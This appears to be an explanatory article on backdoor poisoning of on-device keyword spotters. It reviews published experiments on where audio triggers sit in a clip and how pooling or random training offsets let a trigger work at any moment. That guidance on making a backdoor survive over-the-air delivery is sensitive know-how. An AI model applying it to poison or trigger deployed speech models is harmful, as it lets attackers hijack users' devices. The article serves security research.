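# Backdoor triggers for keyword spotting that work at any moment in the audio

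## How a keyword spotter listens and how a backdoor gets into it

Keyword spotting is the detection of a few chosen words in a stream of sound. A phone that wakes at "Hey Siri" runs a keyword spotter, as do earbuds that react to "stop". The spotter is a small speech model that checks whether a short stretch of audio contains one of the chosen words. Like any model that learns from examples, it can carry a backdoor. A backdoored spotter works normally until the microphone picks up a particular sound, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer that an attacker picked in advance.

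Building such a model in a laboratory is fairly easy. In the early experiments, however, the trigger was at the same point in every recording, and someone who plays a sound near a live device can't control where in the recording it falls. Later researchers tried to remove this restriction.

The spotter runs on the device itself because sending all sound from all devices to a server would cost too much and add privacy risks (Warden, 2018, *Speech Commands*). This local model runs all the time, and the device starts sending audio only once the model detects a likely keyword. The model is small partly because it often has to run on battery power.

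### From one second of sound to a label

A microphone turns air pressure into a signal, which the device measures many times a second, typically 16,000 (16 kHz) for keyword spotting. This sampling rate can represent frequencies up to half its value, 8 kHz. A clip, a fixed-length recording used for training or testing, usually lasts one second and so is a list of 16,000 numbers. This list is a poor input for a small network because delaying the recording by a millisecond changes nearly every number, although the word sounds the same. The software therefore first computes a more compact description of the clip, called its features.

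*Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (Jakuš and Džapo, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind, which detects the single word "Marvin". The software cuts the second of audio into 25 ms frames (400 samples) and starts a new frame every 10 ms (160 samples), so each frame shares 15 ms with the next. The first frame starts at 0 ms and the last one that fits starts at 970 ms, which makes 98 frames.

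The software then multiplies the samples in each frame by a curve, w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46·cos(2πn/N), that fades the frame out at both ends, because a hard cut would smear the spectrum. A Fourier transform gives the power at each frequency. Forty filters between 40 Hz and 7.6 kHz add up this power in bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The software takes the logarithm of each of the 40 band energies, and a discrete cosine transform condenses these logarithms into 20 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The result is a table with 98 rows, one per frame, and 20 columns.

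Details vary between papers. *Scalable Keyword Spotting via Modular Network Expansion* (Khaymonenko, Saladukha and colleagues at Yandex, 2026) uses the same frames but stops after the logarithm and keeps 40 band energies. *JavaScript Convolutional Neural Networks for Keyword Spotting in the Browser* (2018) reports 101 rows per second from 30 ms frames. The extra rows probably come from padding at the ends of the clip, since 30 ms frames without padding also give 98. Milliseconds are therefore a safer unit than frames for comparing triggers across papers.

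The network treats the table like a small picture. In the "Marvin" system, a first convolutional layer slides 32 small filters over it, each responding to a local pattern in time and frequency, and a second layer applies 64 filters to the result. Pooling layers shrink the output along the way, down to 64 numbers, which two ordinary layers turn into one probability. The whole network has 27,649 parameters and takes up about 30 KB after compression. A recurrent network, the main older alternative, reads the rows one after another and retains information from earlier rows as it goes.

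A spotter for several words has one output per class. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. Given a clip of "left", the example network assigns a probability of 0.8 to "left" and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other three classes. These probabilities are called posteriors. Real products smooth them over time and compare them with a threshold before reacting.

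A 0.1-second trigger somewhere in the middle of the clip overlaps 12 or 13 frames, depending on the exact alignment, and 7 or 8 of those lie completely inside it. About an eighth of the table's rows therefore carry some trace of the trigger. At the very start or end of the clip, the trigger overlaps only 10 frames, because there are no frames beyond the edge. Delaying the trigger by 10 ms moves its pattern down by one row.

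### The recordings and the models in use

Most of the experiments use Speech Commands, a dataset Warden released at Google. Its second version has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Some papers still use the first version, from August 2017, which has 64,727 clips. Volunteers recorded themselves through a web page, using phone or laptop microphones wherever they happened to be. The page showed a word for 1.5 seconds while it recorded, so the word's position in the recording depended on how quickly the person reacted. Warden then kept only the loudest one-second stretch of each recording, which tends to put the word in the middle.

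The usual task on this dataset has twelve labels: ten for commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop", one for unknown words and one for silence. Warden's baseline network labelled 88.2% of the test clips correctly, and later models have scored much higher.

Khaymonenko and colleagues say that most deployed systems have a fixed vocabulary and a compact network. Their own base model has about 150,000 parameters. Earbuds and watches need smaller models. In *Sub-Model Short-Term Memory Convolutions for Keyword Spotting Systems on Device*, Warlewski, Czeczko and colleagues (2026) at Samsung built two convolutional spotters with 27,228 and 32,900 parameters, and they consider transformers too heavy for such hardware. Sun and Gao (2026), in *CircleMatch*, use only about 1,000 to 7,000 parameters. Convolutional networks are also the most common choice in research, accounting for 43.9% of the literature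 surveyed in Garai and Samui's *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025), against 12.2% for transformers.

Other spotters let users record their own phrase and compare incoming sound with that template. *OnDA* (2026) describes one that keeps adapting to its owner on the device. Khaymonenko and colleagues judge the open-vocabulary designs less robust in noise. The backdoor experiments deal mainly with fixed-vocabulary spotters.

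A live device receives continuous audio rather than separate clips, so the model classifies a moving window of the most recent second or so. Warden writes that models in products "don't know when words start and end".

### What a backdoor is and who can plant one

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a particular pattern, the trigger. The idea comes from image recognition, where BadNets (Gu et al., 2017) pasted a small patch onto some training pictures and changed their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and afterwards assigned the class to any picture containing the patch.

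The audio version replaces the patch with a sound. *SpeechGuard* (2026) writes the poisoned part of the training set as pairs (G(x), t), where x is a clean clip, G adds the trigger and t is the attacker's label. For a sound that is simply mixed in, the timing can be made explicit:

G(x)[m] = x[m] + δ[m − τ]

Here m counts the samples, δ is the trigger and τ is its offset, the time from the start of the clip to the start of the trigger. Training fits the network to the clean and poisoned pairs together, without distinguishing between them. The poisoned clips contain many different words but share the trigger, so the easiest way for the network to fit them is to predict the label from the trigger.

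A fixed-offset trigger has the same τ in every poisoned clip, so it always occupies the same rows of the feature table. If a trigger works for any τ, it is position-independent, which papers also call dynamic or sync-free.

One possible attacker only supplies data. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points to crowdsourced datasets, to which anybody can contribute. Speech Commands, for example, took clips from strangers through an open web page, but a paid worker then listened to each clip and typed the word, and Warden removed the clips where the answer did not match the label. This check would probably have caught a recording of "yes" labelled "off", but probably not a correctly labelled "off" with a faint extra noise.

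*FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) assumes this kind of attacker, who alters clips of only one class, leaves the labels unchanged and never sees the model. According to NIST, attacks that leave the labels unchanged usually need more poisoned examples but are more realistic.

The other attacker runs the training, and could be a company that trains models for customers or someone who publishes a ready-made model for download. They control the labels, the network design and every pass over the data, and can adjust the trigger while the model learns. In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that the first position-independent audio triggers assume this kind of attacker, which they consider too strong an assumption for many realistic settings. That objection seems fair for a manufacturer that trains its own spotter on its own recordings, but it is less convincing for the many users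 who, as Lan and colleagues note, rely on third-party datasets, models and training platforms because they lack the resources to do the work themselves.

(Wang and colleagues call the data-only attack "gray-box" and the other "white-box". NIST uses the same two words for how much the attacker knows about the model, which is a different matter.)

Whoever runs the training can use random placement, drawing a new offset each time they add the trigger to a clip, so the network may train on the same clip with the trigger in dozens of places. A data supplier has to choose one offset per clip before handing it over, so eighty poisoned clips contain at most eighty offsets.

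Both attackers must also act a second time, at test time. NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test inputs. For a keyword spotter, the attacker usually does the second step by playing the trigger from a loudspeaker near the device.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Papers calculate the poisoning rate over either the whole training set or a single class. Suppose a training set has 10,000 clips, 1,000 for each of ten words, and 100 clips of one word carry the trigger. The rate is 1% over the whole set and 10% within that word's class.

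Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips, 100 for each of ten words. Without the trigger, the model labels 940 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The attacker wants the model to answer "off". The experimenters add the trigger to the 900 clips of the other nine words, and the model answers "off" for 855 of them, so the attack success rate is 95%.

Some experimenters add the trigger to all 1,000 clips instead. Even a useless trigger then scores about 10%, because the model already labels most of the genuine "off" clips "off". Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It*, compute the rate over the entire test set, so a trigger with no effect would score roughly 10% in their experiments with ten words and 3% in those with thirty.

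The same experiments used little poison. In their main comparison of convolutional networks, Koffas and colleagues poisoned at most 80 clips, or 0.59% of the training data with ten words and 0.21% with thirty. The clean accuracy of their small network on ten words was 90.13% without poison and 90.14% with 80 poisoned clips. The clean accuracy of their large network on thirty words fell from 95.14% to 93.52%, though its results varied a lot between runs. An owner who tests the model on ordinary recordings would usually notice nothing.

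Poisoning rates vary widely between papers. Wang and colleagues reproduced seven attacks on speech models at a rate of 20%, more than thirty times the 0.59% above. The attacks succeeded 98.56% of the time on average and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.67 percentage points. Such a high success rate is much less surprising at a poisoning rate of 20% than at 0.59%.

Clean accuracy can also mislead when one class dominates the test. In the "Marvin" system, 10,810 of the 11,005 test clips are some other word, so a program that always outputs "not Marvin" would score 98.2%. The compressed network scores lower, at 97.06%, even though it detects 180 of the 195 "Marvin" clips. For a wake-word detector, missed words and false alarms are more informative than accuracy.

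If every triggered test clip has the trigger at the same offset as in training, a 99% success rate applies only to that offset. It doesn't measure how often the attack works when the trigger arrives 300 ms later.

### Two unknowns for an attacker with a loudspeaker

An attacker who plays the trigger in a room faces two timing problems, which are easy to confuse.

The attacker has no practical way of observing the offset, because the device determines where each window begins. Whether the trigger overlaps the spoken word depends on the speaker, and Lan and colleagues stress that the attacker does not know when a person will start to talk.

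The trigger's position in the window and its position relative to the word can each change while the other stays the same. Suppose a 0.1-second trigger starts 0.2 seconds into the window. If the word starts at 0.5 seconds, the trigger ends before the word begins. If the word starts at 0.1 seconds, the trigger overlaps it, even though the trigger's offset in the window hasn't changed.

The offset determines which rows of the feature table the trigger occupies, while the overlap determines what those rows contain. In a silent stretch, they contain the trigger and a little background noise. During speech, they contain a mixture of the trigger and the voice. In any frequency band where the voice has a hundred times the trigger's power, adding the trigger raises the energy by only about 1% on average. A network could therefore recognise a trigger at every offset but miss it under a loud voice.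 It could also recognise the trigger under loud speech, but only in the rows where it learned it.

Ordinary training already varies the offset a little. The recipe in *JavaScript Convolutional Neural Networks for Keyword Spotting in the Browser*, which follows Google's official TensorFlow code, shifts each clip at random by up to 100 ms in either direction. If an attacker has already mixed a trigger into the clip, the shift moves the trigger and the word together, so the network trains on a slightly wider range of offsets, but the overlap between the two sounds doesn't change.

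Speech Commands makes it hard to study the two unknowns, the trigger's offset and its overlap with speech, separately. Warden's tool tends to put the word in the middle of the clip, so a trigger at the beginning or the end mostly falls into near-silence, while a trigger in the middle mostly falls on speech. Moving the trigger from the beginning to the middle therefore changes both the offset and the overlap, and either could explain a difference in the attack success rate.

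## Two experiments with triggers at a fixed offset

Experiments with fixed-offset triggers can answer two questions whose answers are easy to confuse. The first is which offset makes a trigger easiest for a network to learn. To find out, an experimenter trains a separate model for each offset and tests each model with the trigger at the offset used in its training. The second is whether a trigger learned at one offset also works at another. To test this, the experimenter trains a single model and then moves the trigger in the test clips.

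In *Can You Hear It*, Koffas and colleagues compared how well networks learn a trigger at different positions in the audio. In *Audio-domain Position-independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) moved the trigger after training. An attacker who plays the trigger near a live device needs it to work even when its position differs from the one used in training.

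### One tone in three places

Koffas and colleagues used a pure tone at 21 kHz, just above the range of human hearing, as their trigger. A 16 kHz recording cannot contain this tone, so they converted the Speech Commands clips to 44.1 kHz, which can represent frequencies up to 22.05 kHz. Speech recognisers rarely use that rate, although some public speech-to-text services accept it. The tone is therefore no threat to an ordinary 16 kHz keyword spotter, but the experiments still show which positions in a clip make a trigger easy for a network to learn.

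They threw out clips shorter than one second, which left 21,312 clips of ten words and 58,252 clips of thirty. The attacker's label was "off" with ten words and "on" with thirty. They trained three networks:

- a small convolutional network with 284,778 parameters
- a large convolutional network with 5,975,882 parameters
- an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with 180,569 parameters, which is a recurrent network. This one also has an attention layer, which gives more weight to some moments of the clip than to others.

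Even the LSTM has more than five times as many parameters as the earbud spotters described above.

The tone lasted 20, 40, 60 or 80 ms in the short versions and 250, 500, 750 or 1,000 ms in the long ones. Koffas and colleagues put it at the beginning, middle or end of the one-second clip, or cut it into five equal pieces and spread them over the clip, so that a 20 ms tone became five pieces of 4 ms. They repeated the training 15 times for every combination, because results vary with the random starting weights and the random order of the training clips.

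In a trial with a 20 ms tone in the middle of the clip, 200 poisoned clips were enough for a nearly perfect attack on both convolutional networks. With that many, every position would have scored close to 100%, leaving no differences to compare. The experiments therefore used only 20 to 80 poisoned clips for the convolutional networks and 40 to 160 for the LSTM, which was harder to attack. With a few hundred poisoned clips, most of the differences between positions described below would probably disappear in the convolutional networks.

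For the long tones, position hardly mattered in either convolutional network, partly because a tone that takes up most of the clip can't move far. A 1,000 ms tone fills the clip, so it has only one possible position. A 750 ms tone runs from 0 to 750 ms at the beginning and from 250 to 1,000 ms at the end, so the two versions share 500 ms. The 250 ms tone is the only long tone whose three positions don't touch, so only it properly tests the effect of position.

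No single offset worked best for short tones in every network. In the small convolutional network, the middle was the worst position. The large one learned the tone slightly better at the beginning. In the LSTM, the end was the best position for a continuous tone, with both ten and thirty words. An attacker who doesn't know the network's design therefore can't pick the best offset in advance. Koffas and colleagues suggest that the positions where a network easily learns a backdoor may reveal which parts of a clip it relies on.

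Cutting the tone into pieces often helped more than moving it. The five pieces clearly worked better than every unbroken tone in the small convolutional network and in the LSTM. In the large network they worked better only at 20 ms, since that network learned the longer tones well anyway. Koffas and colleagues attribute the advantage to the number of frames that the trigger touches, and the arithmetic supports this. With 25 ms frames that start every 10 ms, an unbroken 20 ms tone touches 4 or 5 frames. A 4 ms piece touches 2 or 3, so five of them touch about 14 (slightly fewer if a piece lies at the very edge of the clip), roughly three times as many for the same total duration of sound.

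### Why the middle was hard for the small network

Koffas and colleagues attribute the poor result in the middle to the overlap with speech. That is plausible, but the voice can't have drowned out the tone in the usual sense. The clips were originally recorded at 16 kHz, and converting them to 44.1 kHz adds no sound above 8 kHz, so every clip is almost empty around 21 kHz, whether or not somebody is speaking.

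The voice can still interfere indirectly, because the cosine transform at the end of the feature calculation computes each coefficient from all the frequency bands. A loud vowel therefore changes the same coefficients as the tone. The network also uses the middle rows to tell the words apart, so what it learns about the words can interfere with learning a short tone there. The empty region around 21 kHz probably makes this tone easier to learn than a trigger that shares its frequencies with speech.

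An earlier master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), used the same 21 kHz tone on four words ("up", "down", "left" and "right"), with "down" as the attacker's label. For the first network in the thesis, the average success rate was 76.17% with the tone at the beginning, 78.15% in the middle and 75.78% at the end. Koffas suggests the middle did slightly better because most of the useful information in the recordings is there. The later paper gives almost the same reason for the middle doing worse.

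The thesis figures vary too much to support much of an explanation. Each average covers many settings, with different tone lengths, numbers of poisoned clips and lengths of training. The variance around it is about 400, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A gap of two points is small compared with that spread, and Koffas draws no firm conclusion from it. The shortest tone in the thesis also lasted 150 ms, while the later experiments found differences with tones of 20 to 80 ms. The two sets of results are compatible if position matters only for very short tones.

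### A phone demonstration without a timing problem

Koffas and colleagues also played their trigger through the air. They put a backdoored version of the small convolutional network into an Android app that recognises ten words, and installed the app on a Huawei P9 Lite. The app records one-second clips and shows any keyword to which the model gives a probability of at least 50%. They used their strongest setting, which was 80 poisoned clips and a one-second tone.

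That choice removed the timing problem. In training, the tone filled the whole clip, so it appeared in every row of the feature table. If the tone begins 0.3 seconds into a recording when played in the room, it covers the remaining 0.7 seconds, and its last 0.3 seconds fall into the next recording. As long as there is no gap between recordings, one of the two always contains at least half a second of the tone. A steady tone also has the same spectrum at every moment, so the rows it fills resemble the corresponding rows in training, wherever the tone began. If the training clips had instead contained a 20 ms tone in the middle, the tone in the room would have had to fall near the middle of a recording too.

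The experimenters played the tone from a laptop and from home cinema speakers, with the phone next to the source and then 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away, and repeated each test 15 times. In silence, the laptop's success rate was high only when the phone was next to it, while the cinema speakers' rate stayed above 80% up to one metre. When somebody spoke one of the other nine words at a normal volume, the tone was too weak to change the answer, though it did better when the person spoke softly or held the phone further from the mouth. The demonstration shows that ordinary speakers can deliver an inaudible trigger to an ordinary phone, but it doesn't test whether a short trigger works at an arbitrary moment and offers little evidence that the tone can override a spoken command.

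### Moving the trigger by a twentieth of a second

Shi and colleagues varied the trigger's offset at test time, which the phone demonstration avoided. They added a 0.1-second bird chirp as the trigger to 0.5% of 6,396 training clips (about 32), always at an offset of 0.05 seconds. They trained a small convolutional network on this data and tested it on 800 clips with the chirp at various offsets.

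The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the chirp came 0.05 seconds into the clip, as in training, but only 1% to 5% of the time when it came 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in. If all 800 test clips carried the trigger, the sampling error for each rate is less than one percentage point, so an unlucky choice of clips can't explain the drop.

The trigger failed even when it started at 0.1 seconds, only 50 ms from its position in training, or five rows of a feature table with 10 ms steps. The change of offset alone was probably enough to make it fail. The chirp was over by 0.2 seconds, which is mostly before anybody speaks in clips with the word near the middle, as in Speech Commands, so the trigger was still in near-silence, as it had been in training. This makes the failure more informative than one at 0.5 seconds, where the trigger usually falls on the spoken word and the voice might hide it.

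This makes sense because all 32 poisoned clips had the chirp in the same rows, so a detector that checked only those rows would fit the training data perfectly. Training did not reward the network for recognising a later chirp. The network's design matters too, because the last layers of an ordinary convolutional network have separate weights for separate stretches of time.

### How far the result reaches

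About 32 poisoned clips, one small network and one sound are a narrow basis for a general claim, but Koffas had already run a similar test in the thesis with different choices for all three. The trigger was the 21 kHz tone, lasting 0.15 seconds, which was short enough that its three positions did not overlap. Koffas poisoned 100 clips, or 1.83% of the training data, and repeated each experiment three times with three convolutional networks, ranging from about 44,000 to about 4 million parameters.

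The table lists the results for the smallest of these networks below the chirp results. A "split" tone has the same total length but is divided into pieces spread across the clip.

| Trigger in training | Trigger in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chirp at 0.05 s | Chirp at 0.05 s | 98% |
| Chirp at 0.05 s | Chirp at 0.1 s to 0.5 s | 1% to 5% |
| Tone at the beginning | Tone in the middle | 3.07% |
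| Tone at the end | Tone in the middle | 8.49% |
| Tone at the beginning | Split tone | 34.82% |
| Tone in the middle | Split tone | 51.9% |
| Tone at the end | Split tone | 32.13% |

The other two networks in the thesis behaved the same way. The rates for the moved tone are far below the roughly 25% that genuine "down" clips would have contributed, so Koffas presumably left those clips out of the test.

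In the earlier comparison of positions, the tone was in the same place in training and in the test, and the average success rates at the beginning and in the middle were within two points of each other. But a model that had learned the tone at the beginning missed it almost every time in the middle. A reader who saw only the matched tests could easily conclude, wrongly, that position makes no difference.

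The split tone did better than the moved tone, and Koffas suggests this is because some of its pieces overlap the trigger's position in training. Overlap may also help explain why the chirp failed after so small a move. A chirp that starts at 0.1 seconds still shares half its length with the trained position, from 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. But a chirp changes over time, so those rows now contain its first half, whereas in training they contained its second half. A steady tone moved by half its length would leave the shared rows nearly unchanged, so the attack might weaken more gradually. The tone tests don't show whether it would, because they moved the unbroken tone by more than 0.4 seconds.

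Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, extended the test to ordinary 16 kHz recordings, using an audible 0.15-second tone at 7 kHz as the trigger. They tested vocabularies of ten and thirty words and ran each experiment ten times. In the standard version of their large convolutional network, which has about 6 million parameters, the backdoor worked only when the tone was in the same position in training and testing. Changing the last layers removed this restriction in that network. This is the clearest sign that the network's design is part of the cause.

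So the failure is not limited to a bird chirp, 32 poisoned clips or very small models. Adding more clips with the trigger at the same offset probably wouldn't help, because the network would learn nothing from them about other offsets. The thesis used about three times as many clips as Shi and colleagues did and saw the same failure.

All the networks tested with a moved trigger were convolutional. Koffas and colleagues trained their LSTM with the tone in different places but did not move the tone afterwards, so the result may not carry over to recurrent spotters. The exact tolerance, including the sharp drop after only 50 ms, also depends on how the owner trains the model. A common recipe shifts the training audio randomly by up to 100 ms. A chirp that the attacker placed at 0.05 seconds would then reach the network at offsets of up to 0.15 seconds, and the model would probably still recognise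 it at 0.1 seconds, but the shifts would not train it to recognise the chirp at 0.5 seconds. The failure over longer distances appears in every standard convolutional network in these tests.

### The same weakness in pictures

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) had already reported this problem in image recognition in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*. They trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, using a black and grey square of three by three pixels in the lower right corner as the trigger. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test pictures, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. A square that moves sideways by two pixels still covers a third of its old place, so here too a partial overlap was not enough to keep the attack reliable.

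Li and colleagues ran a second test to separate the effect of moving the trigger from the effect of altering the whole picture. They flipped each test picture left to right, which moved the square to the opposite corner. The attack's success rate fell to 1.1% in one network and 0.8% in the other, while accuracy on pictures without a trigger changed by less than one percentage point. Another attack in the same comparison used a symmetric trigger, which looks the same after a flip, and its success rate stayed above 95%. The first backdoor therefore failed because the flip moved its trigger away from the trained position.

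*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, defines the success rate only over pictures outside the attacker's class. The low rates after a flip therefore mean that the backdoor had almost no effect left.

An image classifier can recognise a cat almost anywhere in a picture but miss a small square trigger that has moved by three pixels. This is largely because the training pictures show cats in many positions, so the network has to learn to cope with the variation, but show the trigger in only one. Similarly, people start to speak at slightly different moments, so a keyword spotter learns some tolerance for the timing of a word, but this tolerance doesn't automatically extend to a trigger sound that always came at the same point in the training audio.

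*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects such as a black earring as triggers, and the attack became less successful as the earring moved off the face. This case is more complicated because moving the earring changes both its position in the picture and its position relative to the face. A sound can similarly move relative to both the clip and the spoken word.

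As a remedy, Li and colleagues randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned pictures during training, so that the trigger no longer had one fixed place. The attack with the square then succeeded on 100% of the flipped pictures. They also printed some pictures with the trigger and photographed them from near and far. The standard backdoor failed on these photographs, while the one trained with random changes worked on all of them. There were only a handful of photographs, but they link the laboratory result to conditions where the trigger's position depends on the camera rather than the attacker.

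### Why a live attacker cannot choose the offset

Someone attacking a keyword spotter in a room is in the same position. Suppose a device classifies the latest second of sound every 100 ms, with windows that start 5.0 seconds, 5.1 seconds and so on after it is switched on. If the attacker's chirp reaches the microphone at 5.08 seconds, its offset is 0.08 seconds in the window that starts at 5.0 seconds, 0.18 seconds in the previous window, and 0.28 seconds in the one before that. None of these matches the offset of 0.05 seconds that the model learned.

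The chirp would have had to arrive 30 ms earlier. The attacker does not know when the windows begin, and would also have to allow for the delay in the player and loudspeaker and for the distance, since sound takes about 3 ms to travel one metre. A chirp recorded in a video or radio programme cannot be timed to suit each listener's device.

The attacker can play the chirp repeatedly and hope that it arrives at the right moment. With a 100 ms hop (the time between the starts of consecutive windows), only one window per chirp can have the trigger within 50 ms of the trained offset, or two if both are exactly 50 ms off. A device that classifies more often gives the attacker more chances per chirp, but the trigger is still near the trained offset in only a small fraction of the windows that contain it.

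Koffas gave this as a reason to look for triggers that work in any position, because sound recognition systems receive a continuous stream of audio. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, later optimised their trigger to withstand "onset variations", meaning changes in when it starts. Shi and colleagues responded to the collapse at 0.1 seconds by training the trigger and the model together at random offsets.

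## When the network itself ignores position

A trigger can work at any position without random offsets in training if the network's last layers ignore time. A convolutional layer slides the same filters along the whole clip. If a filter responds to a chirp at 0.05 seconds, it also responds to the same chirp at 0.5 seconds, and the response appears later in the output. The chirp's position mostly starts to matter afterwards, when the network turns this output into one score per keyword.

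Let h_t be the output at time step t, a list with one number per filter, and let T be the number of steps. Many networks flatten this output, which means that they join h_1 to h_T into one long list and give every entry its own weight. The score for a keyword such as "off" is then

score = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_T·h_T

If the trigger covers steps 5 to 16 in every poisoned clip, training adjusts w_5 to w_16 so that the trigger raises the score for "off". If the trigger later arrives at steps 50 to 61, the filters respond as before, but the network multiplies their responses by w_50 to w_61. Training fitted those weights to spoken words, not the trigger, so the trigger may have no useful effect on the score.

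Global average pooling first averages each filter's output over time:

score = w·(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T)/T

The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so the trigger adds the same amount wherever it falls. A pooled network is equivalent to a flattened one in which every w_t equals w/T. A flattened network could therefore learn to ignore position, but nothing in training favors equal weights if the trigger is always at the same offset.

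*ROMAN* (Uribarri, 2026) compared the two designs on artificial signals. In one task, every signal contained the same two spikes, and the class depended only on how far they were from the ends. The flattened network classified 97% of signals correctly and the pooled one 51%, about the same as guessing. In another task, the class depended on whether a certain pattern occurred anywhere in the signal. The pooled network got 100% right and the flattened one 50%, even though the flattened network's training signals had the pattern in many places. Variation in the training data therefore does not always make up for the design.

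### What averaging costs the attacker

A 0.1-second trigger touches about 12 of the 98 frames in a one-second clip. If a filter outputs 1 in those frames and 0 in all others, its average over the clip is 12/98, or about 0.12. A sound that produced an output of 1 in every frame would average 1, so the short trigger needs a response about eight times as strong to reach the same average.

Speech makes this harder. If the filter's response to the voice also averages 0.1 over the other 86 frames, the voice adds about 0.09 to the overall average, nearly as much as the trigger. The network needs a filter that responds strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to words, and must learn it from a few poisoned clips.

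*Unravelling Small Sample Size Problems in the Deep Learning World* (2020) notes that averaging over the whole output can weaken a feature in images too. Several layers of filters reduce the problem somewhat. Three layers of five-frame filters together cover 13 frames, so a 12-frame trigger affects up to 24 output steps, although the outermost steps draw on only a small part of it.

Global max pooling avoids the dilution by keeping only each filter's largest output. In the example, the filter's pooled value is then 1 whether the trigger lasts 12 frames or 98. *Viraliency* (2017) describes an intermediate version that averages the N largest outputs. With N = 12, the example trigger would again produce a 1.

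### The same tone with and without pooling

In *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, Koffas and colleagues tested how pooling affects backdoors. They built a second version of both the large and small convolutional networks from *Can You Hear It*, replacing the flattening step and the fully connected layer after it with global average pooling. They trained each version with the 7 kHz tone mentioned earlier at the beginning, middle or end of the clip, then tested it with the tone in each of the three positions. The attacker supplies poisoned data but cannot influence the network's design.

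In the large network, pooling made the position of the tone unimportant. The backdoor worked with the tone at every tested position, with both ten and thirty words, and needed no more poisoned clips than before. Pooling also removed about 3 million parameters, half of the total.

In the small network, by contrast, pooling made the attack impossible with thirty words, even with the tone at its trained position. With ten words, the tone generally worked better at new positions with pooling than with flattening, but worse at the trained position.

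The table shows the clean accuracies, in percent.

| Network | Words | Last layers | Trained without poison | Trained with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | Flattened | 95.56 | 94.92 |
| Large | 10 | Pooled | 96.18 | 95.81 |
| Large | 30 | Flattened | 94.80 | 94.64 |
| Large | 30 | Pooled | 95.60 | 95.67 |
| Small | 10 | Flattened | 90.27 | 89.56 |
| Small | 10 | Pooled | 91.40 | 90.27 |
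| Small | 30 | Flattened | 88.06 | 87.44 |
| Small | 30 | Pooled | 85.75 | 86.15 |

Pooling improved clean accuracy in three of the four unpoisoned comparisons, so an owner might choose it for that reason and unknowingly make the attack easier. Poisoning lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.13 percentage points. This largest drop occurred in the small pooled network with ten words, where repeated runs varied by about 0.8 points.

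Koffas and colleagues blame the small network's failure on its limited capacity. Replacing its last layers cut it by 92%, from 321,962 parameters to 25,962, and they argue that a model this small can't learn the trigger from a few poisoned clips. But the replacement also made the network average over time, so dilution could have contributed, though it did not stop the attack on the large network.

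Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a keyword spotter can learn. In *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting*, Godavarti (2026) trained a convolutional network with 25,628 parameters that ends in max pooling. It reached 97.1% on the usual twelve-label task. The older network reached 85.75% on the harder task of telling thirty words apart, but its design is probably also part of the reason for the large gap. A modern network of the same size may well have the capacity to learn a backdoor.

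### How rare is the effect?

Koffas and colleagues conclude that pooling can produce a position-independent backdoor, but that this is "very rare". In their view, the network must be large enough to represent the dataset but not so large that it learns incidental details such as the trigger's position. They base this on the two audio networks, three networks that classify film reviews and one image classifier.

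For the reviews, the trigger was a nonsensical five-word phrase in texts of 250 words. One network already used max pooling over the text, and the phrase worked almost equally well in any position. In the other two networks, average pooling made the position nearly irrelevant, but the attack succeeded at most 65% of the time. This may be because averaging dilutes the trigger, which is only 2% of the text. Success rose to as much as 85% when training continued after the network had stopped improving on new reviews, so overfitting helped the attacker.

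The image classifier hardly benefited from pooling. Its trigger, an 8×8-pixel square, succeeded at least 90% of the time only in the position used in training. At other positions it succeeded at most about 33% of the time, and poisoning far more pictures made little difference. Koffas and colleagues suggest that deeper convolutional networks have already discarded spatial information before the pooling layer. If so, the trigger should work everywhere or nowhere, but it still worked in its original position. More likely, the convolutional layers recorded the square's position and passed that information through the pooling layer.

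Six networks are too few to say how common the effect is among keyword spotters. Of the two audio networks, one showed it fully and the other in part.

### How position survives pooling

The argument for pooling assumes that moving a sound moves the filters' output and changes nothing else. The edges of the clip break this assumption.

If a filter covers five frames and gives weight only to the last of them, its output at step t is a copy of the input two frames later. A sound in the last frame of the clip appears in the output two steps before the end. A sound in the first frame would have to appear two steps before the start, where there is no output, so it disappears. After max pooling, the filter gives 1 for the late sound and 0 for the early one, so the pooled value depends on position.

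Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that networks do learn such filters. They put the same image patch in either the top left or bottom right corner of a picture. A network with one five-by-five filter and global max pooling learned to tell the two cases apart perfectly. The filter's input had the usual padding, a border of zeros. Leaving out the padding doesn't solve the problem, because the filter then covers the outermost pixels less often than the others. Padding wide enough for every part of the filter to pass over every pixel removes this difference.

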